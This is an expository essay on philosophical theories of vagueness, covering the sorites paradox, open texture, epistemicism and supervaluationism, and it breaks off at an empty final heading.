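# Epistemicism and semantic indeterminacy: do borderline and unforeseen cases have a correct answer?

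## Borderline cases, unforeseen cases and the sorites paradox

A vague predicate is a word or concept, such as "tall", "heap" or "child", whose range of application has no evident sharp boundary. Vague predicates have borderline cases, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. For example, you could know the exact height of a 180 cm man and of every other man in the country, and still not know whether to call him tall. Philosophers disagree about why. Epistemicists hold that he either is or is not tall, and that nobody can find out which. Defenders of semantic indeterminacy hold that, because of what "tall" means, there is no fact about whether it applies to some men, perhaps including him.

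Further inquiry can settle much ordinary uncertainty about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who looks as if he might or might not be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case relative to looking, and perhaps relative to the index. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. By contrast, with the man of 180 cm there seems to be nothing left to measure. Asking "tall compared with whom?" does not help either, because even if the comparison is limited to, say, adult men in one country, some of them still fall in the middle.

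### Extension, bivalence and excluded middle

The extension of a predicate is the set of things it truly applies to. For example, the extension of "tall" (for an adult man) is the set of tall adult men. Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Excluded middle is the logical law that "P or not P" holds for every statement P, for example "either he is tall or he is not tall".

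Applied to a man who is borderline tall, excluded middle says that he is either tall or not tall, while bivalence says that the statement "he is tall" is either true or false. Bivalence follows from excluded middle if we assume that "P" is true exactly when P, and false exactly when not P. If he is tall, the statement is true, and if he is not tall, it is false, so by excluded middle it is one or the other. Anyone who accepts excluded middle without bivalence must reject a step in this argument. Supervaluationists do so by counting a statement as true only if it is true on every admissible way of drawing the line. Bertrand Russell instead rejected excluded middle itself. Black (1937), in *Vagueness*, quotes his 1923 remark that the law holds for precise symbols but "is not true when symbols are vague", and Russell thought that all symbols were vague.

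Bivalence already implies a boundary. If every statement of the form "this man is tall" is true or false, then every man is either in the extension of "tall" or outside it. So if the men are lined up by height, somewhere a man in the extension stands next to a man outside it.

### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox leads to the same boundary from premises that most people would readily accept. Its name comes from *soros*, Greek for heap, and tradition credits it to Eubulides of Miletus (around 400 BCE). Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, presents it as three judgements that all seem true but cannot all be true together: ten thousand grains make a heap; adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap; one grain does not make a heap.

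For "tall" the argument goes as follows. Let T(n) stand for "a man n millimetres in height is tall".

1. T(2000). A man of two metres is tall.
2. For every n, if T(n), then T(n − 1). Taking away a millimetre never turns a tall man into one who is not tall.
3. Therefore T(1500). A man of a metre and a half is tall.

Applying the step premise (line 2) to 2000 gives T(1999), and applying it to 1999 gives T(1998). After 500 applications we reach T(1500), which is plainly false. Each application uses only the rule that from "A" and "if A then B" one may infer "B".

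Accepting the conclusion does not solve the problem, because sorites arguments come in pairs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* points out. We can also start from a man of 1500 mm who is not tall, add a millimetre at a time, and conclude that a man of two metres is not tall. Anyone who accepts both arguments must say that the same man is both tall and not tall.

The step premise is the natural one to reject, and there is an argument against it that does not depend on the paradox. The logician George Boolos observed that a premise of this sort implies not only harmless conditionals about neighbouring cases but also, in our example, "if a man of two metres is tall, then so is a man of a metre and a half", which anyone would reject. Roy Sorensen suggested that people find the premise attractive because they hear it as a loose generalisation like "people have ten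 toes", which allows for the odd person with eleven. That may be right about people new to the paradox, but it does not explain why the paradox still troubles those who have learned to read "every" strictly.

They are troubled by what follows from denying the step premise, which says that for every n, if T(n) then T(n − 1). In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, denying it is equivalent to saying that this conditional is false for some n. A conditional of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So there is a sharp boundary, a number n such that a man of n millimetres is tall and a man one millimetre shorter is not.

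A one-millimetre cutoff also follows without the step premise. The *line-drawing* version of the paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents, starts only from the undisputed facts that a man of 2000 mm is tall and a man of 1500 mm is not. By the least number principle, any non-empty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. Let k be the smallest whole number from 1500 to 2000 such that a man of k mm is tall. Since k is not 1500, k − 1 is still in the range, so a man of k − 1 mm is not tall, although he is only one millimetre shorter than a man who is.

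One possible response to the paradox is to reject classical logic. In intuitionistic logic, which grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's mathematics, "some n fails" does not follow from "not every n passes", because an existence claim requires an instance. In 1983 Hilary Putnam proposed a treatment of the sorites that seemed to run along these lines. An intuitionist can reject the step premise without claiming that there is a boundary, although intuitionists have their own least number principle, which may bring the paradox back. Those who keep classical logic have to explain what "there is a last tall man in the line" means. Epistemicists take it literally.

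### Peirce and the speaker's habits

In his entry "vague" for the *Dictionary of Philosophy and Psychology* of 1902, Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, called a proposition vague when, for some possible states of things, it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker would have taken the proposition to rule them out or allow them if he had considered them. By "intrinsically" he meant that the uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", and not through any fault of the interpreter. In a passage Black quotes, Peirce adds that a speaker with such habits would count the state of things as excluded one day and admitted another. Only a perfect knowledge of the speaker's mind would reveal this variation, because the questions had never, or not often, come up.

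Agler's *Peirce and the specification of borderline vagueness* credits Peirce with being the first, before Russell, to distinguish borderline vagueness from other kinds of looseness in language. The word "child" is ambiguous, since it can mean an offspring of any age or a young human being. It is also general, since it covers girls and boys. And in the sense of "young human being" it is vague, since there is no evident day on which childhood ends. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which sense she meant, but she cannot in the same way make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen", because that was never one of its senses.

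Peirce's definition depends on what the speaker would have said about a state of things he never thought of, so it covers unforeseen cases. It fits the heap less well, although Peirce used the number of grains of sand that make a heap as an example in 1892. People often come across middling heaps and men of 180 cm, yet their habits remain unsettled, so the rarity of the question can hardly be the whole explanation. An epistemicist might accept everything Peirce says about one speaker's wavering and still hold that "tall" has an exact extension, provided that something other than that speaker's habits fixes it, such as the usage of the whole community.

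### Waismann's cat and Waismann's gold

Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, discussed unforeseen cases in "Verifiability" (1945). His German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) reports that William Kneale suggested the English "open texture". Waismann was arguing against the view that one can translate statements about material objects into statements about sense experience and so verify them once and for all.

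Waismann imagined checking a report that there is a cat next door by going to look at it, touching it and getting it to purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or it turns out that under certain conditions it can come back to life after dying. Waismann thought that our concept of a cat does not settle whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, because "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions". His other example is a metal that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. He admitted that such things do not happen, but said that they might, and that no definition is so tight that "every nook and cranny is blocked against entry of doubt". (He made an exception for logic and mathematics, whose concepts he called closed.) J. L. Austin, writing at Oxford at about the same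 time, imagined a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thought that we would not know what to say, and would not conclude that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

The cat example partly blurs the difference between being uncertain whether the statement is true and there being nothing for it to be true of. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, complains that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate semantic and epistemic points. Most later writers take the semantic reading. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the predicate holds of it. On this definition, open texture is a form of semantic indeterminacy, so an epistemicist will doubt that any predicate has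 it. A more neutral definition is that nobody delimits a concept in advance for every possible case, which leaves open whether the undelimited cases have answers.

On a view that goes back to Putnam and Saul Kripke, words for natural kinds refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. Scientists now define gold by its atomic number. If "gold" always referred to the element with that number, then the strange metal either was gold or was not, and a laboratory test could determine which, even though no speaker in 1945 had an opinion. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they ask what makes a word a natural-kind term and who has to intend it as one. The view is much less helpful for words like "chair" or "house".

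### A tall man and two mothers

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. He said that more accurate rules can cure vagueness, while open texture has no cure and is "something like" the possibility of vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the cure with a rule that a man is tall if and only if he is at least 1.835 m in height. The rule is arbitrary, but any English speaker could have proposed one like it, since everybody knows that the line has to be drawn by height. The man of 180 cm is a borderline case of this sort. His height falls between those of clearly tall and clearly not tall men on a familiar scale, and speakers have met many men like him.

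The word "mother" raises a different kind of difficulty. The woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth were always the same person until doctors could fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to another woman. Simon Blackburn uses this example in his *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, adding the woman who rears the child, a role that adoption had already separated. He says that "mother" is not vague, and that it is fruitless to ask which woman is the real one, because the word is not adapted to the new circumstances. The case involves no scale, and no series of small steps leads from one woman to the other. "Woman whose egg grew into the child" and "woman who bore the child" applied to the same person in every earlier case, so past applications of "mother" fit both descriptions equally well. Whether anything else about past use could favour one of them is a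 separate question.

Shapiro and Roberts describe such cases as failures of a presupposition, something that speakers took for granted in using the word, though they do not claim that every instance of open texture works this way. They add that a community can then decide the case, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". None of these responses shows that the case had no correct answer under the word's old meaning, just as agreeing on 1.835 m as the cutoff for "tall" does not show that "tall" had no boundary before.

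Some words have both borderline and unforeseen cases. In the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. Roller skates and toy trucks are fringe cases that the drafters could have thought of, but a hoverboard would have been new to them. Égré finds a similar contrast in image classifiers, programs that score a picture against a set of categories. Sometimes two categories get nearly equal scores, and sometimes even the best category scores so low that the picture seems to belong to none of them. He identifies the second situation with Waismann's problem. The mother case doesn't quite fit this scheme, since the old word applies rather well to each of the women.

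People can easily give up too soon on questions that seem to have no correct answer. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end. Israel Scheffler concluded from such cases that appeals to meaning never close an inquiry. Few philosophers go that far, and nobody has proposed a comparable test for "tall". Is there a correct answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall, or to which of two women is the mother of a child? And would the existence of a correct answer make any difference to what anyone should do?

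## Epistemicism: sharp boundaries that nobody can know

Few people believe epistemicism when they first hear of it. Its best-known defenders are Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), and Roy Sorensen, in *Blindspots* (1988) and *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001). Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says they need to give a reason to believe the boundaries exist and explain why we cannot locate them. Without these, he thinks, the view would seem hardly better than a superstition.

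### Reasons to believe in the boundaries

Williamson starts from classical logic. He considers it and the ordinary two-valued account of truth "vastly superior to the alternatives in simplicity, power, past success, and integration" with other theories. He would give them up only if vagueness forced him to, and he thinks it does not. Speakers hesitate over borderline cases and disagree about them, but they would do the same if there were a boundary they could not see. Wright rejects epistemicism but concedes this point. He regards the claim that there is no fact about borderline cases as a theory of how speakers behave, not something we observe.

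Williamson's main argument is that denying bivalence leads to a contradiction. Suppose somebody points at the 180 cm man and says "he is tall". Call this utterance u.

1. u says that he is tall.
2. If u says that he is tall, then u is true if and only if he is tall.
3. If u says that he is tall, then u is false if and only if he is not tall.
4. u is neither true nor false. (This is what the opponent of bivalence claims.)
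5. He is not tall. (From 1, 2 and 4, since u is not true.)
6. It is not the case that he is not tall. (From 1, 3 and 4, since u is not false.)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, and Williamson rejects line 4. Nearly everyone accepts lines 2 and 3, and the argument does not use excluded middle. Intuitionists can accept every step and agree that nobody should assert line 4. But they do not conclude that u is true or false, because that inference requires classical logic.

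Other opponents have to find a fault elsewhere in the argument. Traditional supervaluationists reject line 2 because, on their account of truth, "u is not true" does not entail "he is not tall". Wright describes a milder response. Suppose that whenever "he is tall" is neither true nor false, "it is true that he is tall" is false. The two statements are then true in exactly the same circumstances, which is most of what we want from line 2, but we can no longer infer "he is not tall" from "u is not true".

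Wright would reject line 4. He thinks that in a borderline case nothing has settled the matter, which leaves open both that the man is tall and that he is not. His evidence is that competent speakers may disagree about such a man without either of them making a mistake. If the man had a third status that ruled out both being tall and not being tall, both speakers would be wrong. Wright never asserts that u lacks a truth value, so he never reaches the contradiction. This seems to be the best reply to Williamson, but Wright still has to explain what "nothing has settled the matter" means, if it means neither that there is no truth nor that we cannot know it.

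Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin, who are supervaluationists, accept lines 2 and 3 along with bivalence, and use "determinately true" for whatever usage settles. Williamson replies that their view differs from his only in rhetoric. Domosławski (2022), who defends epistemicism in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, says the remaining question is whether "determinately" means anything that an epistemicist could not capture in terms of obstacles to knowledge.

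Dorr (2005) points out in *Williamson on Epistemicism* that dropping the word "true" does not remove the ignorance either. Either the man is tall or he is not. We do not know that he is, and we do not know that he is not. So either he is tall and we do not know it, or he is not tall and we do not know that. Anyone who accepts excluded middle and admits that we don't know whether he is tall seems committed to this conclusion, whatever she thinks about bivalence.

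Williamson also asks us to imagine cooperative people who know everything relevant. In Dorr's simplified version, we show a group of them a borderline heap and ask each to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all do as we ask, either all of them say "yes" or none does. By removing grains and asking again, we could find the point at which they stop saying "yes". Dorr answers that if it is indeterminate whether the object is a heap, it is also indeterminate whether a person who says "yes" has done what we asked. One person might say "yes" while another stays silent, and there would be no fact about which of them had done as we asked.

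Sorensen imagines two identical short boys who grow at exactly the same rate, one of whom starts a second before the other. It seems that the first boy must also finish becoming tall before the second. So at some moment the first is tall and the second is not, although a boy who grows six centimetres a year grows only about two millionths of a millimetre in a second. Wright replies that "start earlier, finish earlier" holds only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. Water has finished evaporating from a bowl when none is left, which is a precise condition. "Has become tall" is much vaguer than "has grown a bit", so a tiny head start need not produce an earlier finish. This is a fair answer for someone who already believes in indeterminacy, but an epistemicist will say that it assumes what is in dispute.

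Epistemicism also draws support from problems with its rivals. Most people reject it because they cannot believe in a boundary that nobody can know, but MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, argues that nonclassical theories of meaning are committed to unknowable boundaries too. If usage allows several places to draw the line for "tall", then there is presumably a lowest allowed place, and nobody knows where it is. Domosławski similarly argues that if usage is too coarse to select one line, it is hard to see how it could be fine enough to select exactly one collection of lines. MacFarlane still resists epistemicism. He thinks this requires both an argument that words cannot impose unknowable boundaries and a theory of meaning that does without them, and he tries to supply both.

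### Margin for error

Suppose that you look down at a crowd of exactly 20,000 people in a stadium. You can know by eye that there are more than 10,000. You cannot know that there are exactly 20,000, and if you guessed that number you would be right by luck, since you would have made the same guess about a crowd of 19,900. Say that crowds within 2,000 of the actual one are too similar for you to tell apart reliably. Williamson's margin for error principle is that you know something only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases, which here means all crowds from 18,000 to 22,000. So you can know that there are at least 18,000 people, because that is true in every one of those cases. You cannot know that there are at least 19,000. That is true, but it would be false of a crowd of 18,500, and you could not tell the difference. In general, for any number n:

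If you know by eye that there are at least n people, then there are at least n + 2,000 people.

Peter Mott objected in 1998 that we often judge in ranges. Someone who estimates that a tree is 15 metres high, and knows that her estimates are accurate to within 5 metres, can say that it is between 10 and 20 metres. Mott thought that if the tree is exactly 20 metres high, she knows that its height is in this range, although the range would be wrong for a tree one metre taller. Williamson replied that she does not know her own margin exactly either, so she cannot rely on the range being correct right up to 20 metres.

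Mario Gómez-Torrente noticed that each added "we know that" requires another margin. Suppose that the margin for "bald" is one hair and that a man stops being bald at 1,000 hairs. Then we could truthfully put "we know that" in front of "a man with no hair is bald" at most 999 times, and the thousandth would make the sentence false. This is odd, since it seems nobody could be wrong about whether a man with no hair is bald. Williamson answered that even if the meaning of "bald" guarantees that a hairless man is bald, it does not guarantee that anybody knows this, let alone that they know that they know it. His answer seems right, since few people have any intuition about whether the sentence is still true after a hundred repetitions.

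### Why the word might have meant something else

The ordinary principle cannot explain why we do not know where "tall" begins. Suppose we have fixed the comparison group and the shortest tall man is 1,803 mm, so that anyone of 1,803 mm is tall. If this statement is true, it is necessarily true, because that height is enough to be tall however much men's heights vary. It therefore holds in all similar cases, and the principle does not rule out our knowing it. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, gives the example of whether 17 is a small number. We do not know, even though 17 could not have been any larger or smaller than it is.

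Williamson's solution is to consider how the meanings of words could have differed, as well as how the world could have differed. If Jack had had less hair, "Jack is bald" might have had a different truth value. But if "bald" had had a slightly more demanding meaning, the sentence might have been false even with the same hair on Jack's scalp. Dorr states the revised principle roughly as follows: you know something by making a particular judgement only if you judge truly in all sufficiently similar situations in which you make that judgement. Philosophers call this requirement metalinguistic safety.

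Suppose that the meaning of "tall" depends on how the whole community uses it, leaving aside how millions of uses could determine one exact height. Some people could easily have used the word a little less freely, and the boundary might then have been at 1,806 mm. Nobody would have noticed, and you would still have been inclined to say "a man of 1,803 mm is tall", but you would have been wrong. So you do not now know that a man of 1,803 mm is tall, even though it is true. You do know that a man of two metres is tall, because no small change in usage would have made that false.

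Some critics doubt that small changes in use can change a word's meaning. People once defined the metre by a particular metal bar, and careless talk about metres did not change how long a metre was. Perhaps "tall" also keeps its meaning until usage changes a lot. Domosławski replies that epistemicism requires only that meanings could easily have been different, not that they drift over time, and that people could easily have chosen a slightly longer bar.

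### Objections to the explanation

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, accept for most of the paper that vague words have sharp cutoffs, but argue that Williamson has not explained why we cannot know them. Their main claim is that metalinguistic safety is not necessary for knowledge, because people can know things even when their words could easily have expressed a falsehood. Suppose a committee came within one vote of swapping the meanings of "four" and "five", and everyone would have adopted the change except a shepherd who would not have heard about it. He would have kept saying "two and two make four", which would have been false in the new common language, yet he knows now that two and two make four.

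A defender could reply that the shepherd's own word would not have changed its meaning until he heard about the vote, so he would not have judged falsely. But this reply is risky for Williamson, because his explanation requires that small differences in other people's usage that you would never have heard about could easily have changed the meaning of your word "tall".

Williamson has a reason, independent of vagueness, for considering situations where a sentence means something else. A pupil who guesses that a theorem is true does not know it, although the theorem could not have been false. So requiring knowledge to be safe from error is trivial in mathematics unless the requirement covers such situations. But the pupil's ignorance can also be explained by the fact that guessing could easily have led him to a false belief about a different theorem. Dorr mentions a proposal of this sort,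 that you know something only if the mechanism behind your belief could not easily have produced a false one. He then asks whether we have no mechanism that could lead us to believe that chartreuse is yellow without that risk. On this proposal, it is no longer obvious that borderline truths are unknowable.

Another possible repair is to say that we are ignorant of a fact about a sentence. The sentence "a man of 1,803 mm is tall" could have meant something else, so it is contingent that it expresses a truth. The ordinary margin for error therefore applies to this fact, and the epistemicist needs no new principle. But this explains our ignorance about the sentence, when the question was why we don't know whether the man is tall.

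Magidor and Kearns also argue that even if knowledge required metalinguistic safety, it would not follow that we cannot know the cutoffs. In a puzzle by Adam Sennet, which Domosławski discusses, someone knows every fact about how people use "rich" and how its meaning depends on that use, and he keeps its meaning fixed. The word could then not easily have meant anything else, but the rest of us would be just as puzzled about borderline rich people as we are now. An epistemicist could reply that we would be ignorant for a different reason, since we would not know where he had fixed the cutoff, but then unstable meaning is not what makes a word vague.

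Wright objects that margins for error explain too little. He imagines a row of canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Nobody can tell by eye which is the last cane under six feet, but anybody can find it with a tape measure. A margin for error explains why judging by eye fails, but not why every method fails to find the boundary of "tall". The metalinguistic version gives a partial answer. We know exactly which lengths count as under six feet, but to learn which heights count as tall we would have to know how the whole community uses the word and how meaning depends on use, and nobody is close to knowing that. Our ignorance doesn't show that no possible inquirer or machine could know it, so on Williamson's account "nobody can know" should probably mean that nobody like us can.

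We are also ignorant about where the boundary is not. If it is at 1,803 mm, it is not between 1,805 and 1,806 mm, but we do not know that either. Wright says that Williamson has not explained this ignorance. Domosławski's version seems to explain it, because if the boundary could easily have been a few millimetres higher, we are not in a position to know that it isn't.

Wright's point about justification is harder to answer. Besides not knowing where the boundary is, we have no idea what would justify even a tentative belief about its location. The margin for error principle relies on whatever we know being true, but a justified belief can be false, so the principle does not extend to justification. Wright suggests that neighbouring cases do not differ significantly by our standards of justification. This may well be correct, but someone who denies that there is a boundary can say it too.

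### Truths that nothing makes true

Sorensen explains the ignorance differently. Suppose some moment is the last "noonish" one, the last that counts as around noon. Sorensen holds that nothing makes it true that this moment is noonish and false that the next nanosecond is. Jago (2013), in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*, sets out the position in terms of truthmakers, the things in the world that make statements true. For example, the existence of Mount Everest makes it true that Mount Everest exists. On Sorensen's view, a borderline truth has no truthmaker, so there is nothing for anyone to detect, and a true belief about it could only be a lucky guess. His conclusion is stronger than Williamson's, because someone who knew everything about how people use a word might be able to work out Williamson's boundary, but would find nothing in the world that bears on Sorensen's.

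On Sorensen's view, truth does not depend entirely on what the world is like. Two possible worlds could agree in every fact, yet a man could be tall in one and not in the other. The philosophers David Lewis and John Bigelow held that this is impossible, and it is at least as hard to believe as a sharp boundary. Williamson's view does not have this consequence. His defenders can say, as Domosławski does, that a man of 1,803 mm is tall because his height is great enough, and that a slightly shorter man's is not. Jago raises another problem for Sorensen, who believes that some cases are on the border of being borderline. Jago argues that whether a statement has a truthmaker is always determinate, which leaves no room for such cases.

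### Keeping some tolerance

Epistemicists usually admit they have to reject the intuition that a tiny difference never matters. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that they can keep most of it. Like Sorensen, who compared the step premise to a loose generalisation, he thinks we confuse a harmless principle with a paradoxical one. In his view, our intuitions come from perception and imagination, and we can picture a man growing by a little bit but not by exactly one millimetre. The principle that seems obvious to us is therefore something like "speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are still fast", which allows exceptions in the way that "dogs bark" does.

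This seems plausible for the loose generalisation, but Watson also holds that you are justified in believing that a speed is fast whenever you are justified in believing that it differs only slightly from a fast one. This looks paradoxical because, if you know the speeds, you can apply the principle repeatedly until you are justified in believing that a crawling car is fast.

Watson proposes, more radically, that bivalence can hold without a sharp boundary. He imagines wallpaper that fades from black to white but consists of infinitely small black and white dots. Every point is black or white, and there is no line with only black on one side. He thinks the fast and "not fast" speeds are similarly mixed in the borderline zone, because meaning depends on use, which is erratic there. Applied to "tall", this means that some man is tall while another who is imperceptibly shorter is not, as any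 epistemicist must say, but there is no shortest tall man.

The drawback is that some men who are not tall are taller than some men who are. Watson points out that speakers do judge borderline cases inconsistently, and the drawback may be small for "bald", since the arrangement of the hair matters as well as the amount. For "tall" only height matters, and Wright treats it as a requirement on the word that anyone taller than a tall man is tall. Most speakers would probably give up tolerance before that requirement. The rule Watson suggests for settling borderline cases also needs a restriction. It counts a statement as false if an ideal jury would agree that it is false, and as true otherwise. Without a restriction, if the jurors cannot agree about a man, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" will both be true.

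### The man of 180 cm and the two mothers

Williamson and Sorensen agree that exactly one of the answers "tall" and "not tall" is correct for the man of 180 cm. They also agree that we should assert neither because we cannot know which is correct, and they disagree only about why we cannot know.

Williamson's argument for bivalence has no premise about scales or small steps, so it applies to the two mothers as well. If "the woman who gave birth is the child's mother" says something, then it is true or false, and the same goes for the woman who supplied the egg. So the correct answer might be one woman, the other, both or neither. The explanation of our ignorance fits this case less well, because it is easy to believe that slightly different habits of speech would have moved the line for "tall" by a few millimetres, but less clear that they would have moved "mother" from one woman to the other.

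Williamson holds that when nothing in the use of a word favours applying it, the word by default does not apply. He imagines a word, "dommal", stipulated to apply to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal, and says that cats are not dommals. Wright finds this hard to accept. If a hiring committee decides that Jones will get an interview and that nobody without a doctorate will, and then adjourns, it would be strange to conclude that Dr Smith will not get one. If we applied Williamson's default to the mothers, and past use favoured neither woman, then neither would be the child's mother, although everyone had always assumed that a child has one. An epistemicist would do better to say that past use does favour somebody.

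Opponents can also make a reply here that is harder to make about the tall man. Williamson's argument applies only to utterances that say something, as line 1 requires. If speakers always presupposed that one woman fills both roles, then perhaps "she is the mother" says nothing definite, and so nothing true or false, when two different women fill them.

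## Supervaluationism: true on every admissible way of drawing the line

Suppose somebody invents the word "nice" for numbers and lays down two rules, that every number above 15 is nice and that no number below 13 is. Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses a word like this to illustrate his view that vagueness is "deficiency of meaning". Neither rule covers 14, so he thinks that "14 is nice" is neither true nor false. Williamson, who holds that a word does not apply when nothing favours applying it, would presumably have to say that 14 is not nice. Fine's answer seems more natural here, because the inventor could add a rule that 14 is nice, or a rule that it is not, without contradicting the first two.

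Fine thinks "tall" is deficient in the same way, although nobody ever laid down rules for it. He traces the central idea of his theory, supervaluationism, to a 1958 book by Henry Mehlberg. Rosanna Keefe later defended the theory in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000).

### Supertruth

A precisification of "tall" is a way of drawing a sharp line for it. It is admissible if it respects the word's clear cases and its links with other words. For example, "at least 120 cm" is not an admissible line for adult men, because it would make clearly short men tall. Fine considers precisifications that make every vague word in the language precise at once. Since nothing is vague within any one of them, the ordinary classical rules for "and", "or" and "not" apply there. He then defines truth for the vague language:

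- A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification.
- It is superfalse if it is false on every admissible precisification.
- Otherwise it is neither.

For Fine, truth is supertruth. His reason is that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

Suppose "tall" has just three admissible cut-offs, at 179, 181 and 183 cm, and three men of 190, 182 and 180 cm stand in line from tallest to shortest. The last tall man is the tall man with no tall man after him.

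| Statement | Cut-off 179 | Cut-off 181 | Cut-off 183 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 190 cm man is tall | true | true | true | supertrue |
| The 182 cm man is tall | true | true | false | neither |
| The 180 cm man is tall | true | false | false | neither |
| The 180 cm man is tall or not tall | true | true | true | supertrue |
| The 180 cm man is tall and not tall | false | false | false | superfalse |
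| If the 180 cm man is tall, so is the 182 cm man | true | true | true | supertrue |
| If the 182 cm man is tall, so is the 180 cm man | true | false | true | neither |
| There is a last tall man | true | true | true | supertrue |
| The 190 cm man is the last tall man | false | false | true | neither |
| The 182 cm man is the last tall man | false | true | false | neither |
| The 180 cm man is the last tall man | true | false | false | neither |

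Excluded middle holds for the man of 180 cm, but bivalence fails. Every logical truth of classical logic is likewise true on each precisification, so it is supertrue even when its parts are neither true nor false.

### Penumbral connections

The two conditionals in the table link the same two borderline statements, but only one is supertrue. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, after the penumbra, a word's borderline region. Some hold between the borderline cases of one word. For example, if a man is tall, so is any taller man. Others hold between different words. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing is both.

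Suppose the blob is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is then neither true nor false, although its parts have the same status as the parts of "the blob is pink and red". So the status of an "and" statement does not depend only on the status of its parts. This is Fine's main argument against treating "neither" as a third truth value with its own truth tables, and he thinks it also defeats many theories based on degrees of truth. Supervaluationism gets these cases right because no admissible precisification makes the blob both pink and red, while some make it both pink and small.

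The theory also offers a solution to the sorites paradox. On every precisification, "tall" stops applying at some millimetre, so the step premise is superfalse. But that millimetre differs between precisifications, so no particular one is definitely the exception to the premise. Fine suggests that this is partly why people accept the premise. He adds that any exact number would seem arbitrary, as does the number of straws that breaks a camel's back, even though nothing in that case is vague.

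### A last tall man who is nobody in particular

In the table, "there is a last tall man" is true, although "he is the last tall man" is not true of any of the three men. Critics find this incredible. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, recalls that Jamie Tappenden called their complaint the objection from upper-case letters. The capitals mark the critic's emphasis in insisting that if "either A or B" is true, then EITHER A OR B must be true. Varzi's advice is to take this feature of the theory or leave it.

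Fine replies with an ambiguous sentence. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place for money, but each half of the sentence is true on only one of those meanings. Nobody rejects excluded middle because of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye answers that an ambiguous sentence is not true just because it would be true however we disambiguated it. Ambiguous words can also change meaning within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", and vague words do not do this as easily.

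The supervaluationist can also seem dishonest, because she asserts that there is a cut-off and then explains that she does not mean there really is one. She can answer with the "definitely" operator, D, where "Definitely P", or DP, is true if P is true on all admissible precisifications. She can assert that there is a last tall man and deny that anyone is definitely the last tall man. Both claims are supertrue, so the second does not retract the first. She can also accept Dorr's conclusion that either the man is tall and we do not know it, or he is not tall and we do not know that. If knowledge requires definiteness, this is true on every cut-off, yet there is no answer that we are missing. The result is still strange, but the epistemicist is in a weak position to object on that ground, since her belief in a cut-off at one exact millimetre is strange too.

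Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, following David Sanford, ask why precise languages should tell us anything about a vague one. Having borderline cases is part of the meaning of "small", and making the word precise seems to remove them. Fine's answer is that the ways we can make a word more precise are already part of its meaning. Once the language contains D, "some men are borderline tall" is true on every precisification, because the sentence is about all the precisifications together.

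### Reasoning with "definitely"

Supervaluationists usually call an argument valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. On this definition the argument from P to DP is valid, since if P is true on all precisifications then so is DP. But some familiar ways of reasoning now fail:

- Conditional proof allows us to infer "if P then Q" once we have derived Q from P. Here it would give "if he is tall, he is definitely tall", which is false of the 180 cm man on the 179 cut-off.
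- Contraposition turns "P, therefore Q" into "not Q, therefore not P". Here it would take us from "he is not definitely tall" to "he is not tall". The premise is supertrue of the same man and the conclusion is not.
- Reductio allows us to deny whatever leads to a contradiction. "He is tall but not definitely tall" leads to one, since "he is definitely tall" follows from its first half. But we cannot deny it, because it is true on the 179 cut-off.

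These failures are embarrassing because supervaluationists present their theory as a way to keep classical logic. Fine accepts the failures and changes the rule so that, if Q follows from P, we may conclude "if definitely P, then Q", although he needs a more complicated rule when "definitely" is itself vague. He can also point out that, in a language without "definitely", the valid arguments from premises to a single conclusion are exactly the classical ones.

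Varzi prefers a different definition of validity, on which an argument is valid if, on each precisification taken separately, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The step from P to DP is then invalid, since on the 179 cm cut-off the 180 cm man is tall but not definitely tall. All three ways of reasoning are safe on this definition. Williamson and Keefe object that it is unfaithful to supervaluationism because supertruth plays no role in it. Varzi answers that we often reason from premises that are not definitely true. For example, you may be unsure whether a man counts as small and still reason that, if he is, anyone shorter is small too. Varzi's definition seems closer to how people reason about borderline cases, but it gives supertruth a smaller role in the theory.

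### Truth and supertruth

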